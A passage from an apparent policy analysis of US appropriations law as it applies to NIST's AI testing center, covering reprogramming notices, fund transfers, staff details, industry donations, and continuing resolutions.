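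The months before that are less clear, because the Commerce Department announced the institute before Congress had passed the 2024 appropriation. Under GAO's reasoning about NASA, NIST could plan the institute in this period without notifying the committees. If NIST hired people for the institute or permanently reassigned staff to it before the appropriation passed, it should have notified the committees first, because GAO treated those steps as signs that an agency had created something new.

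Szakal's slides mention no notice, but NIST may still have sent one. Section 505 requires agencies to notify two committees but does not require them to publish anything. Notices may never become public, and those that do can appear in unexpected places. For example, OpenOMB's *Operations and Support*, which reproduces OMB's apportionments, has a footnote giving notice that the Secret Service intended to move $8.2 million from another account.

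### The two renamings

The Center's two name changes appear to fall under Section 505, which covers a reprogramming that "renames offices". But if NIST changes only the name and moves no money, it can argue that there was no reprogramming and that the rule never applied.

This argument has some support elsewhere in the act. Congress barred the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission from taking any action to carry out a reorganization until the committees had notice. That ban applies whether or not money moves, and Congress did not write one for NIST. But renaming an office hardly ever requires moving money between programs. If section 505 applied only when money moved, the word "renames" would have almost no effect, and lawyers generally avoid readings that make part of a law useless. Under the same ban, the commission must also follow section 505, which suggests that the drafters thought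 the section already covered reorganizations. The broader reading seems better, but no court or GAO decision on the Center has settled the question.

The case for notifying Congress was stronger for the 2025 renaming, because the institute's duties changed along with its name. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that Lutnick planned to "reform" the institute and gave it a new list of duties, including assessing foreign AI systems and working against "burdensome" foreign regulation. That is close to the ordinary meaning of reorganizing an office's activities. Neither the announcement nor the slides that NIST (2025) presented the same month mentioned Congress. Because the announcement described plans, the department could still have notified the committees before carrying them out.

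In 2026 the duties stayed almost the same, and the new name followed a presidential order. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order covers letters, press statements, websites and policy documents, and that it applies only as far as the law allows. The order therefore does not excuse an agency from a notice requirement in a statute. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) reports that the order set no deadline for agencies to switch, so NIST had time to wait 30 days.

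The dates suggest that it did not wait. Trump signed the order on September 29, and news reports were using the Center's new name by October 12. For the notice period to have ended by then, NIST would have had to write to the committees by September 12, more than a week before Trump proposed the term at the United Nations. It is possible that NIST did so, but it is more likely that officials thought a new name did not require notice, or did not consider the question. (The new fiscal year began on October 1 under a stopgap law, but such laws normally keep the previous year's conditions in force.)

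Even if NIST broke the rule, the practical consequences would probably be small. The money spent improperly might amount to some staff time and the cost of updating a website. Notifying the committees would have been more useful in 2025, when they could have asked which of the institute's older projects the new duties would replace.

### Reporting to the White House

The informal reporting line to the White House, which the Associated Press described in November 2026, has worried outside observers most, but it is probably the change least likely to require notice. According to the story, carried by ABC News, critics feared the administration could alter or mute the Center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the Center more influence and perhaps more money.

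Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, had earlier described a more formal arrangement. It reported on October 12 that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the Center to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the Center. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

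Whether this requires notice depends on how far the officials' work with the White House has gone. If they only brief the White House or take suggestions from it, they still hold the same posts, NIST still pays for the same work, and no money has moved. It is hard to call this a reprogramming, even on a broad reading.

A formal move would be different, because section 505 specifically covers relocating employees. Giving Kratsios and Cairncross official authority over the Center would also look like a reorganization. And if the three officials left the Center's staff altogether, the 5% limit on staff cuts could apply. Three people are 5% of a staff of 60, and a larger share of anything smaller. NIST could again reply that it was moving people and not money, but this would be less convincing than for a change of name, since salaries are a large part of what the Center costs. (If the officials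 stayed on NIST's payroll while working for the White House, that would raise separate questions about lending staff.)

Neither news story mentions a notice to Congress or establishes that the three officials have moved. The Center still seems to be working through its parent, NIST, which is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide issued under the Center's new name. The guide explains how to measure how much AI adds to what people can do.

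This gives the administration an incentive to keep the arrangement informal, because a written transfer of authority would probably require 30 days' notice and invite questions from both committees, while a standing phone call would do neither. The call could have just as much influence over which models the Center tests and what it says about them. Section 505 also doesn't cover a decision to stop publishing results, because such a decision moves no money or staff. Members of Congress started asking about that in August, after the reports had stopped.

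### Growing and shrinking under the same rule

The case for leaving NIST this much freedom is that the Center would have started later without it. AI developers also release models faster than Congress passes budgets, and officials start planning a budget long before anyone knows which models the Center will need to test. If a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, NIST can move another $500,000 into testing immediately and a larger amount within about a month.

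The same rule would let a hostile NIST director or Commerce Secretary cut the Center just as quickly. NIST could reduce its budget by 64%, from $11 million to $4 million, 30 days after writing to the committees, which could object but not block the cut. NIST might even claim that it did not have to write to them, because the explanatory statement provides "up to" $10 million and $4 million is within that limit. That argument would be risky, since NIST's own budget documents put the Center at $11 million and GAO has used such documents before. But NIST could avoid needing it by moving the $7 million to other AI research and treating the whole AI line as the program.

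The 30 days' warning offers more protection against one large cut than against gradual ones. A director who cuts $500,000 in each of two consecutive years stays below 5% both times, although the Center has lost about 9% of its budget. Leaving a post vacant after a resignation may not count as a reprogramming, at least until NIST spends the unused salary on something else. A few such decisions could damage a small office as much as a single large cut, and the committees might never receive a letter about them.

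## Transfers, borrowed staff and outside money

NIST can reprogram only the money already in its STRS account. If the Center needs more than the other laboratories can spare, the rest has to come from another federal account, another agency's staff or a private company. Each source requires separate legal authority.

### Moving money between accounts

A 1950 rule, now the *Withdrawal and credit* section of the U.S. Code, allows an agency to move money from one appropriation account to another "only when authorized by law". Without this rule, the Commerce Department could ask Congress for money for weather satellites and spend it on AI tests. The Congressional Research Service says the rule applies even to two accounts of the same agency, such as NIST's laboratory and construction accounts.

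For 2026, the U.S. Congress let the Commerce Department transfer up to 5% of any of its appropriations into its other accounts, but no appropriation may grow by more than 10% as a result.

The STRS account could receive at most $124.9 million, which is 10 percent of its appropriation. That is more than 11 times the Center's $11 million base and over four times the $27 million total in NIST's 2027 budget submission. The limit is this high partly because the appropriation includes $405 million for local projects, which the Center cannot use. Ten percent of the laboratories' own funding would be $84.4 million.

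| Possible source in the Commerce Department | 2026 appropriation | Most that could leave (5%) | Last day for new obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and research at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | $4,540.4 million | $227.0 million | September 30, 2027 |
| Periodic censuses | $1,171.8 million | $58.6 million | September 30, 2027 |
| NIST construction | $385.9 million | $19.3 million | None |
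| Bureau of Industry and Security | $235.0 million | $11.8 million | September 30, 2026, but none for $94 million of it |
| NIST manufacturing programs | $212.0 million | $10.6 million | None |

NIST's two other accounts could supply only $29.9 million in total, so a transfer near the limit would need money from other Commerce agencies. NOAA could in principle provide all of it, but a lawyer could argue that its operations account has nothing to transfer because Congress fixed the use of every dollar through tables and project lists. The same argument applies to NIST's manufacturing account. Even without such accounts, the rest of the department could supply more than $150 million, so the limit for STRS would still be $124.9 million.

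How NIST could spend the money once it arrived is less clear. Transferred money keeps its original purpose and restrictions unless a law specifically provides otherwise. Congress passed such a law for NASA, so money transferred there takes on the purposes and time limits of the account it enters. The Commerce Department's clause has no such wording. Under a strict reading, census money would still have to pay for census work after it moved to NIST. That would make the transfer authority almost useless, since agencies usually transfer money to spend it on something else, and GAO might well read the clause more generously.

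The time limit is firmer. GAO forbids agencies from "parking" expiring money in an account with no end date unless a law allows it. One-year money moved to STRS in August would still expire on September 30.

The Center's best source of transferred money may be the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The bureau's appropriation covers the "national security activities" of the Commerce Department, and the Center's assessments of Chinese models arguably fit that description even on the strict reading. Transferring 5% of the bureau's appropriation would more than double the Center's budget, but would leave less money for export controls.

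The department must give the appropriations committees 30 days' notice of any transfer, as it must for a large reprogramming. It must also take the money from an agency with its own supporters in Congress, which may be why it seems to use this power so little. NIST's budget submission shows $5.8 million in transfers into STRS in 2025. The Justice Department provided $1.5 million for law enforcement standards, and the General Services Administration $4.3 million for modernizing computer systems. None came from another Commerce account, and NIST expected none in 2026.

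The department could also use the 5% rule to take up to $62.5 million out of STRS in 2026. Congress barred NIST from transferring the money set aside for local projects, so the full amount would come out of the laboratories' funding, cutting it by about 7.4%.

### Paying another agency for the work

The Center could also get more testing done without a larger appropriation by sharing the work with other agencies. It runs unclassified tests, so it would probably need help to find out whether a model can produce classified facts about nuclear weapons. An Energy Department laboratory has the cleared staff and the classified information needed to check the model's answers.

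NIST could pay for this under the Economy Act of 1932, which lets one agency order goods or services from another on four conditions. NIST must have the money available and decide that the order is in the government's best interest. The laboratory must be able to do the work itself or get it by contract. NIST must also decide that a company could not do it as conveniently or cheaply. The last condition is easy to meet for a classified weapons test and much harder for ordinary cloud computing, which several companies sell.

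Another clause in the 2026 act bars agencies from transferring the money it provides to other agencies unless an appropriations act allows it. The Economy Act is not an appropriations act, but the clause probably does not block Economy Act orders. The Congressional Research Service treats these orders as purchases, not as transfers that enlarge another agency's budget. The price must match the actual cost, so NIST could not overpay a laboratory to support the laboratory's other work.

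Other agencies can also order work from the Center. If the Pentagon wanted it to test a model for military use, NIST would normally have to bill the Pentagon. Another section of the U.S. Code requires NIST to charge other agencies for its work unless Congress has specifically given it money for the job, though NIST may waive the charge when its costs are nominal. The Center could therefore grow by finding federal customers, but it could not use their payments for tests of its own choosing.

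DoD's *Financial Management Regulation* (2012) also bars military customers from using the Economy Act to buy a service that the other agency must already provide by law and has an appropriation for. The Center's duties already include assessing foreign AI systems, so the Pentagon might have trouble justifying payment for a routine assessment of a Chinese model. A test designed around a particular weapons system would be easier to justify.

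The other restriction is that the agency doing the work must commit the money before the customer's appropriation expires. The customer must cancel any part of the order that is still uncommitted by then. If a Pentagon office placed a large order with one-year money on September 20, the Center would have ten days to commit the money. This deadline does not apply to NIST's own orders, because STRS money does not expire.

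### Working capital and modernization funds

A working capital fund pays for shared costs and recovers the money by charging the people who use what it buys. NIST has one, and 15 USC 278b lets it pay for any activity that NIST's governing statute authorizes. In principle, the fund could buy a computing cluster for testing models and recover the cost from the Center and other users over several years.

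NIST needs legal permission to put appropriated money into the fund, and for 2026 Congress let it transfer up to $9 million from STRS. The transfer could help the Center make one expensive purchase in a year when its budget is too small, but it would not increase what the Center can afford in the long run, because the Center would have to repay its share through charges.

Another agency also can't extend the deadline on expiring money by paying it into the fund in advance. Budget Counsel's *Revolving Fund* explains that only income the fund has earned is free of time limits. Money a customer pays in advance keeps the customer's own deadline, as GAO decided in 2001 in a case about a Library of Congress fund.

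The Commerce Department has a separate working capital fund, which charges the department's agencies for shared services. NIST expected the fund's charges to STRS to rise by $5.6 million in 2027. That increase equals about half the Center's base and 39% of the amount NIST added to the whole STRS account for rising costs.

Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to help agencies replace outdated computer systems and improve their security. GSA runs the fund, and a board chooses among agencies' proposals. Agencies usually have to repay at least part of the money. The fund's authority to make new awards was due to end in December 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

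The Center might be able to justify a request to the fund for a secure system to handle test results, because that is an information technology project with a clear end. Salaries for people who test models year after year would be a poor fit for the fund's purpose. The fund was probably the source of the $4.3 million that NIST received from GSA in 2025, but the budget submission names neither the fund nor the project, so the money may have had nothing to do with the Center.

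### Lending and borrowing staff

Agencies can also lend each other staff. In a "detail", an employee works temporarily in another post and then returns. Because the lending agency often keeps paying the salary, a detail can move resources without transferring money between accounts.

GAO used to let agencies freely lend out staff while continuing to pay them. It reversed this position in *Questions Concerning the Detailing of HHS Employees* (1985), after a federal employees' union complained about an antipoverty office in the Department of Health and Human Services. The office had lent out 78 people, 63 within the department and 15 to other agencies. It paid them about $1.8 million from its own appropriation, mostly for work unrelated to its grants. The department argued that its regional offices had nothing left to do and that the loans avoided layoffs.

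GAO let those loans stand but announced a stricter rule for future ones. An agency that pays staff to do another agency's work is using its appropriation for something Congress did not fund, and the borrowing agency gets more help than Congress paid for. The borrower must therefore repay the lender unless the loan costs very little, or the work relates to the lender's own duties and helps the lender carry them out. The rule also applies between offices of the same agency that have separate funding.

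In *Non-Reimbursable Detail Agreements*, the Commerce Department's lawyers advise that staff loans under the low-cost exception should last no more than a year and that the department should approve at most 120 days at a time.

These rules would apply to the three senior officials whom the administration reportedly planned to move from the Center to the White House. Suppose all three went to the Office of Science and Technology Policy and NIST kept paying them. At $169,279 each, the top salary NIST proposed for new AI staff, they would cost about $508,000 a year before benefits. That is more than 6% of the office's own 2026 appropriation of just under $8 million, so it would be hard to call the cost negligible.

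NIST could instead rely on the exception for related work. If the officials spent their time arranging model tests across the government, their work would be close to the Center's own, but if they were writing speeches or negotiating with Congress about AI laws, the White House office should repay NIST. An informal arrangement leaves few records of which kind of work they do.

Congress set a simpler rule for staff loaned to the Commerce Secretary's office. Once an employee has been on loan for 180 days in a fiscal year, the office must repay their salary and expenses for the entire period, whatever the work was. Congress can also loosen the general rule. GAO's later decision *B-211373.2* describes exceptions for the State Department that allow details of up to a year without repayment, and longer ones for up to 15 people at a time.

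Borrowing staff is more attractive to the Center than lending them. NIST's 2027 budget request includes two senior specialists in offensive cybersecurity, at salaries of $143,913 and $169,279. An intelligence agency might lend the Center a similar specialist for free, since learning what new models can do would help that agency too. But the arrangement would depend on the agency's priorities, and a specialist who returned to the agency after six months would take most of the experience with them.

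The 1985 decision also shows how an administration could lend out most of a small office's staff while still spending the office's money. The union called the loans an impoundment, meaning the department was withholding money Congress had provided. GAO disagreed because the department had spent the money on salaries. If NIST lent most of the Center's testers to other agencies, it might break the rule on repayment or the requirement to notify Congress, but by GAO's reasoning it would not be impounding the Center's funds.

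### Why an agency cannot simply accept a donation

The objection to unpaid staff loans is part of a broader ban on augmentation, which means adding to an appropriation from an outside source without legal authority. When Congress gives a program $10 million, it also decides how big the program should be. If officials could raise another $10 million from friendly companies, Congress would lose control of its size, and a program that Congress had tried to shrink could keep going on private money.

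A related rule requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury, where only Congress can appropriate it. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006) covers both rules. If a company sent the Center a check for $5 million and no law let NIST keep it, NIST would have to deposit the money in the Treasury. Having the company pay the Center's cloud bill directly would not solve the problem, because the Center would still be getting something its appropriation was supposed to cover.

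Congress often makes exceptions. In the 2026 act, it let the International Trade Administration keep $20 million in fees and the Commission on Civil Rights accept gifts. The paragraph on STRS contains no such permission, so NIST has to rely on permanent laws.

Congress repealed NIST's own gift law in 1964, and a note in the U.S. Code's *Working Capital Fund* section cites the Commerce Department's general gift law. This law lets the Secretary of Commerce accept property that helps the department's work. Gifts of money go into a separate Treasury fund that the Secretary controls. A donor could ask for its money to support the Center, but the Center's managers could not spend it on their own authority.

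NIST's governing statute also lets it accept donated equipment, cash donations and visiting researchers from industry. The most useful authority for the Center is probably the one that lets federal laboratories generally enter cooperative research and development agreements. Under such an agreement, a company can contribute money, staff, services or equipment to joint research, and the laboratory can contribute any of these except money. The work must be real research within the laboratory's mission, so an agreement that just disguised a donation could be challenged.

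### Model access, computing credits and donated tools

Free access to a model is the easiest contribution to defend. The company is supplying what the Center will examine, much as a manufacturer might send a ladder to a safety laboratory. The company also benefits if the Center reports flaws it can fix before release. A cooperative research agreement would clearly cover this exchange. The gift law is a less certain basis because it covers property, and access to a model over the internet is closer to a service.

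That argument depends on what the Center does with the access. If it uses a company's model to measure that model's ability to write malicious code, the model is the subject of the test. If its staff use the same free access to write their own software or summarize documents, the company is paying one of the Center's ordinary office expenses. The Center would then need permission to accept the access as a donation.

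Computing credits are more clearly an augmentation, since they replace something the Center would otherwise have to buy. NIST could accept them under a cooperative agreement if they supported the joint research, but unrestricted credits would be harder to fit into such an agreement. Credits also tend to work only on the donor's machines, which would be awkward if the Center wanted to test a competitor's unreleased model there.

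Donated tools fall somewhere between property and services. NIST could accept a server, or probably a copy of a testing program, as ordinary property under the gift law. A free subscription is more like a service, and the company can end it. If a tool scores test results, the Center would also have to check that the tool does not favor its maker.

Industry can offer far more than the Center's budget. On October 8, 2026, the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that uses AI for science. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and that Anthropic and Google also contributed. OpenAI's pledge is about 18 times the Center's base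 budget.

These figures probably overstate what the companies are giving up. A credit worth $1 million at list price costs the donor less than that to provide, and the companies may not deliver everything they pledged. Still, the announcement shows that companies are willing to contribute far more to federal AI work than the $2 million the Center is short.

The Genesis Mission is a weaker precedent than it appears, because its scientists mainly use the companies' products to do research, while the Center decides whether such products are dangerous. A chemist who depends on free credits may come to prefer one company's model, and that preference does little harm, but if the Center came to prefer one, it could miss a serious risk or understate it.

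### The companies being tested

People usually worry that the Center would go easy on these companies if they donated, but donations could also influence it less directly. The Center's managers might avoid expensive tests that a donor did not want to support, or postpone a critical report until the next batch of credits arrived. Even if none of this happened, a favorable report on a donor's model would be harder to believe, and companies that gave nothing could complain of unfair treatment.

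One could reasonably reply that the Center already depends on the companies, because the access they voluntarily give it to unreleased models is itself a contribution in kind. On this view, refusing computing credits would not make the Center independent.

The reply is right about access, but it does not justify accepting everything else. Only the developer can provide an unreleased model, whereas the Center can rent computers from many suppliers. Donated computing credits can also give a company more power than model access does. A developer that withdraws access stops the Center's test of its own model, but a major donor that withdraws the credits used for all the Center's experiments can also delay tests of its competitors' models and of Chinese models.

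Spreading the donations among several companies would reduce that power, as would credits that the donor could not cancel early. Neither would stop the Center from planning its work around the industry's continued generosity. (Charging every tested company a fee set by law would raise some of the same problems, but the companies could not decide each year whether to pay.)

The safest choice is for the Center to pay for its own computing. NIST's 2027 request could help by adding $1.8 million for equipment and $1.9 million for communications, utilities and similar charges as part of the Center's expansion, along with $3.0 million for research contracts. Congress has not approved any of it. Until it does, free credits will remain tempting, especially when a company offers them near the end of a project and the Center has run out of computing time.

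## Continuing resolutions, anomalies and shutdowns

Congress has not decided whether to pay for the computing and staff that NIST requested for the Center in fiscal 2027. Since October 1, 2026, the Center has run on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded, usually at the previous year's rate, until regular appropriations pass.

Congress has needed at least one continuing resolution in all but three fiscal years since 1977. It passed the current one unusually early because both parties wanted to avoid another shutdown like 2025's 43-day one, as Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*. The House voted 220–205 in July for a version that ended on December 4. The Senate rewrote it and moved the end date to December 11, and the House accepted the changes 370–48 on September 1. Congress had not finished any of the 12 regular spending bills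 for 2027 by then.

### The limits on spending

The law, as printed in the Congressional Record on the day of the House vote, gives agencies money "at a rate for operations as provided in" the 2026 appropriations acts. This means an account that received $365 million for 2026 can spend at a pace of about $1 million a day. OMB usually releases the money in proportion to the share of the year the stopgap covers.

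This limit applies to the whole account. GAO's manual on spending law interprets "projects or activities", the phrase Congress uses to set the rate, as the total appropriation rather than the separate jobs within it. NIST's STRS account therefore has a rate of about $1.25 billion a year, including the money for local projects, and the Center has no legal rate of its own.

The stopgap also keeps the "authority and conditions" of the 2026 act in force, except for two sections that do not concern reprogramming, so NIST must still notify the appropriations committees before it moves a large amount of money to or from the Center.

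A second limit, known as the ban on new starts, bars agencies from using stopgap money to "initiate or resume any project or activity" that had no funding available in 2026. The ban applies to particular activities, so an agency can break it even with plenty of money in its account.

The remaining limits concern early spending. Programs that normally hand out most of their money in October, such as grants to states, may not do so if it would limit Congress's final choices. More broadly, every agency must take "only the most limited funding action" that will keep its existing work going. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* attributes both limits to the fact that Congress has not yet made its final decisions for the year.

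The rule on grants hardly affects the Center, which mainly pays for staff, computing and contracts. The broader instruction does affect it, but Congress attached no number to it, so a NIST manager can't look up how much computing is "the most limited" amount needed to continue testing. The instruction probably works by making managers cautious, since an official who waits for the full-year act is unlikely to get into trouble.

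OMB may release money for salaries faster than the normal rate if an agency would otherwise have to furlough staff (send them home without pay), but the agency must first cut or postpone its other administrative costs. For the Center, this could mean keeping its engineers while delaying purchases of the equipment they use.

### Whether the ban on new starts reaches the Center

The Center existed in 2026 and NIST had money for it, so keeping it open in 2027 is not a new start. Testing a newly released model is not a new start either, because the Center already tests models. A new line of work, such as a program to test robots, is harder to classify.

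Congress defined the equivalent ban for the Defense Department down to individual budget lines and even "subprograms" within them. Congress left "project or activity" undefined for civilian agencies such as NIST.

The ban also depends on whether money was available for the work in 2026. GAO has interpreted this wording to allow an activity that an agency could lawfully have funded the previous year, even if it chose not to. NIST's laboratory money covers the "necessary expenses" of the whole institute, which could easily have included testing robots, so on that reading NIST could start the program now. The ban would mainly block work that NIST had no legal power to fund in 2026, such as a duty Congress created afterwards.

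One clause in the stopgap, however, suggests that a broad account is not always enough to avoid the ban. The Treasury Department pays for its headquarters from a broad account for salaries and expenses, yet Congress wrote a specific exception so that the Treasury could prepare to host a G7 finance summit. The drafters may simply have been careful, but a cautious lawyer at NIST could cite the clause as a reason to delay anything that looks like a separate new program.

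The Center's own launch, as the US AI Safety Institute, was a better test of the ban on starting new activities under a stopgap than the robots were. A stopgap was funding NIST when the Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, and the regular appropriation still had not passed when the department named the institute's first director in February 2024. NIST already had money for AI research and measurement in 2023, so it could argue that the institute continued existing work under a new name. The ban did not stop the launch, although NIST had to pay for any early work out of its existing budget.

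The ban covers only money the stopgap itself provides, so NIST could pay for a disputed program from earlier years' STRS balances, which do not expire. It may have little left for this, because it planned to commit about $14 million more to AI in fiscal 2026 than it received for the year.

So the ban on new starts is a minor obstacle for the Center. A stopgap mainly holds down the STRS total, which makes NIST less likely to find money for an expansion.

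### What the 2027 stopgap costs the Center

NIST wants to raise the Center's budget from $11 million to $28 million. The table shows how much of each annual budget would be available from October 1 to several possible end dates if NIST spread the money evenly over the year.

| Stopgap ends | Days from October 1 | At $11 million a year | At $28 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2026 | 72 | $2.2 million | $5.5 million |
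| March 19, 2027 | 170 | $5.1 million | $13.0 million |
| March 31, 2027 | 182 | $5.5 million | $14.0 million |
| September 30, 2027 | 365 | $11.0 million | $28.0 million |

By December 11 the Center will have had a little over $3.3 million less than at the requested level. By the end of March the gap would be $8.5 million, more than three-quarters of its current annual budget.

These figures are estimates of what NIST is likely to give the Center, not legal limits. At the 2026 rate, NIST's laboratories receive about $166 million over the 72 days, so NIST could give the Center the full $5.5 million by using 3.3% of that money. NIST would have to notify Congress, take the money from other laboratories, and explain how a sudden expansion fits with an instruction to do only what is necessary. If Congress then refused the increase, the Center would have spent half of its $11 million in less than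 a fifth of the year.

The president's request would cut NIST's laboratory funding to $729.2 million, but the stopgap continues it at an annual rate of $843.9 million. Over 72 days the difference is about $22.6 million, nearly seven times the Center's shortfall. The account therefore has more money from which to expand the Center than it would have if Congress had approved the request on time.

A long stopgap would also leave the Center a difficult second half of the year. Suppose that it spends $5.5 million by March 31 and Congress then approves $28 million. The Center would have $22.5 million left for the remaining 183 days, so to use it all by the end of September it would have to spend about four times as fast as it does now. Few small offices can hire or sign contracts that quickly. The money would not expire, which makes this much less damaging than it would be for an office with one-year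 funding, but tests that the Center could have run in winter would take place in summer or later. (OMB can also hold up money after Congress enacts it, as it did with NASA's science funds, according to Decker (2026), in *White House withholds NASA science funds*.)

### The full-year resolution for 2025

Sometimes Congress abandons the regular appropriations bills and passes a continuing resolution for the rest of the year, as it did in March 2025. That resolution kept NIST under the 2024 act for another year. *Letter to the Honorable Tom Cole*, by OMB director Vought (2025), cites the 2024 act for Commerce, Justice and science "as continued by section 1101(a)" of the full-year resolution.

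The 2024 guidance allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the Center, but Congress did not renew it for 2025. The committees could still tell NIST they expected it to follow the old figure, but they had no current document to cite. If NIST had cut the Center's funding to $2 million and the committees had objected, it could have replied that the $10 million figure was for a different year.

Before Congress passed the full-year resolution, OMB's *FY 2025 Full-Year Continuing Resolution Assumptions* proposed giving agencies even more freedom. It would have dropped the ban on new starts, a restriction that makes less sense when no later act is coming. It also proposed letting agencies depart from the 2024 act's local projects and its limits on particular programs, and it cited full-year resolutions from 2011 and 2013 as precedents. The final law may differ from this proposal. The added freedom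 would have done the Center little harm, because the 2024 act contained no amount for the Center that NIST could depart from.

The resolution did block the Center's first real chance to grow, the $47.7 million increase for AI in NIST's 2025 request. This happened without anyone having to vote against the increase, because OMB's list of funding changes for the full-year resolution included no increase for NIST. The list's only item for the Commerce Department cancelled $9.56 billion in a fund for one-time expenses.

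The stopgap that ended the 2025 shutdown set its rate "as provided in the applicable appropriations Acts for fiscal year 2025" (Congressional Record, 2025). For NIST, that meant the full-year continuing resolution, which had copied the 2024 act. NIST therefore operated at funding levels set in March 2024 until the president signed the 2026 act in January 2026. AI developers released several generations of models in those 22 months.

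### Anomalies

Congress can give particular programs exceptions, called anomalies, to a stopgap's general rules. The 2027 stopgap has dozens of them. Some kinds of anomaly would help the Center more than others, depending on what they change.

| What the anomaly does | Example in the 2027 stopgap | What a similar one could do for the Center |
|---|---|---|
| Lets a program spend its money faster | The Census Bureau may spend as fast as it needs to prepare for the 2030 census | Let NIST begin the expansion before Congress passes a full-year act |
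| Adds money | The Indian Health Service receives an extra $75.8 million a year for staffing and running new or enlarged facilities | Pay for the expansion without taking money from other laboratories |
| Lifts the ban on new starts | The Treasury may prepare for the G7 finance summit | Remove any doubt about a separate new program |
| Extends the life of old money | Unspent funds for regional internet networks last until September 30, 2027 | Very little, since STRS money does not expire |
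| Extends an expiring law | The National Flood Insurance Program continues | Nothing, since the Center has no law of its own |

The first kind is common because it appears to cost nothing. It lets an agency spend more of its annual money early, assuming a later act will cover the rest of the year. If Congress never provides more, the program has to slow down in spring or summer.

The verb in an anomaly also affects how much discretion OMB has. Money for the census "may be apportioned" at the faster rate, which leaves the decision to OMB. For a series of weather satellites at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, Congress wrote that money "shall be apportioned" at the rate needed to keep the planned launch dates, which gives OMB much less room to refuse. If Congress ever writes an anomaly for the Center, the word "shall" would help the Center more than a slightly larger sum.

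Agencies suggest anomalies to OMB, which chooses among them and sends a list to Congress. The appropriations committees and party leaders negotiate over the list, and an anomaly takes effect only if Congress puts it in the law. In July 2026 OMB asked for anomalies for Navy ships and munitions, among other programs, according to Defense Daily's *White House Seeks Exceptions From FY ‘27 Continuing Resolution Limitations In Shipbuilding*. The House's July version had no anomaly for the Commerce Department, and the Senate's version had three, for the census, the satellites and the internet networks, but none for NIST.

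On November 23 the White House sent Congress a new list of anomaly requests for the next stopgap. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* that the 12-page list covered 22 Pentagon programs. The notable requests included $5 billion for missile defense, $2 billion for NASA's return to the Moon and $70 million for monitoring biological threats and infectious diseases. Rosenberg mentions no request for NIST or the Center, but a $17 million increase could be too small for a news summary, so the omission is only weak evidence that the White House did not ask for one.

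A request for the Center would be consistent with the administration's budget, which already proposes the increase, and one sentence modelled on the census clause would be enough. But the Center would first have to persuade NIST, then the Commerce Department, and then OMB. At each step it would compete with programs that can describe the damage more easily, such as a satellite program that can give the date and cost of a delayed launch, while the damage from an AI test that nobody ran is much harder to describe.

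### The December 11 deadline

By December 7, four days before the stopgap was due to expire, Congress had not agreed on a replacement. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that the Senate was preparing a large package that would combine funding into early 2027 with the annual defense policy bill, a farm bill and other measures. House leaders preferred a separate funding bill. Negotiators were also arguing over whether to bar spending on offensive operations against Iran.

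Some opponents of the Senate's approach wanted a stopgap to pass. Rosa DeLauro, the top Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, warned that adding other bills could make the process collapse (Rosenberg 2026, *Quote of the Day*).

Reports differ on when the House plan would end. Rosenberg gives March 19, while *Appropriations Update* (2026), a newsletter from the same day by the lobbying firm Brumidi Group, gives March 31. The White House reportedly preferred the later date, and some Democrats wanted an end date in February, according to Trapnell (2026) in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*.

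The difference between the two March dates is small for the Center, about $360,000 of spending at its present rate. Whether Congress passes another stopgap or a regular 2027 act matters much more. None of the leading plans would complete the regular act for NIST in December, so the Center will probably wait until at least February or March for a decision on its increase. The midterm elections have made the outcome harder to predict, because a new Congress takes office in January and Democrats will control the Senate.

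### Protections in a stopgap

A stopgap can also protect agencies and the people they fund. The simplest protection is that last year's funding level and conditions automatically continue while the stopgap lasts, even if the administration has asked for deep cuts, unless Congress specifically changes them. NIST's other laboratories have benefited from this since October.

Congress can also add new restrictions. In May 2026 OMB proposed a rule on how federal agencies award grants. According to Inside Higher Ed's *OMB Grants Rule Delayed Until Mid-December*, the rule would give political appointees more power over awards, and critics feared that politics would replace scientific merit. The Senate added a clause to the 2027 stopgap that bars OMB from issuing the rule, or a similar one, through December 11. The clause would have suspended the rule if OMB had issued it before the stopgap became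 law.

This protection is narrow. A public policy scholar told the American Institute of Physics that OMB staff can probably keep preparing the rule during the pause (*Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill*, 2026). Vought has said the rule will not take effect before January 1 in any case, so the pause may have delayed it by only about three months from its original October 1 target.

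The pause also has a drafting weakness. Many clauses in the stopgap last until "the date specified in section 106(3)", so Congress can extend all of them by changing that one date. The clause on grants instead uses a fixed date, December 11. If Congress changes only the date in section 106(3), the protection will still end on December 11 even though the funding continues.

The stopgap law that ended the 2025 shutdown reversed federal layoffs made while the government was closed and barred new ones until January 30, 2026. Congress could use a stopgap to protect the Center in a similar way, for example by forbidding NIST to cut the Center's staff or move the Center out of NIST while the stopgap lasts. Such a clause would be easier to pass than a separate law, because members who do not care about AI testing would still vote for the bill to keep the government open. But the clause would need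 renewal every few months.

### When funding lapses

If a stopgap expires before Congress replaces it, agencies that depend on it have a funding lapse, usually called a shutdown. The Antideficiency Act then bars them from making most new commitments, including paying employees for further work.

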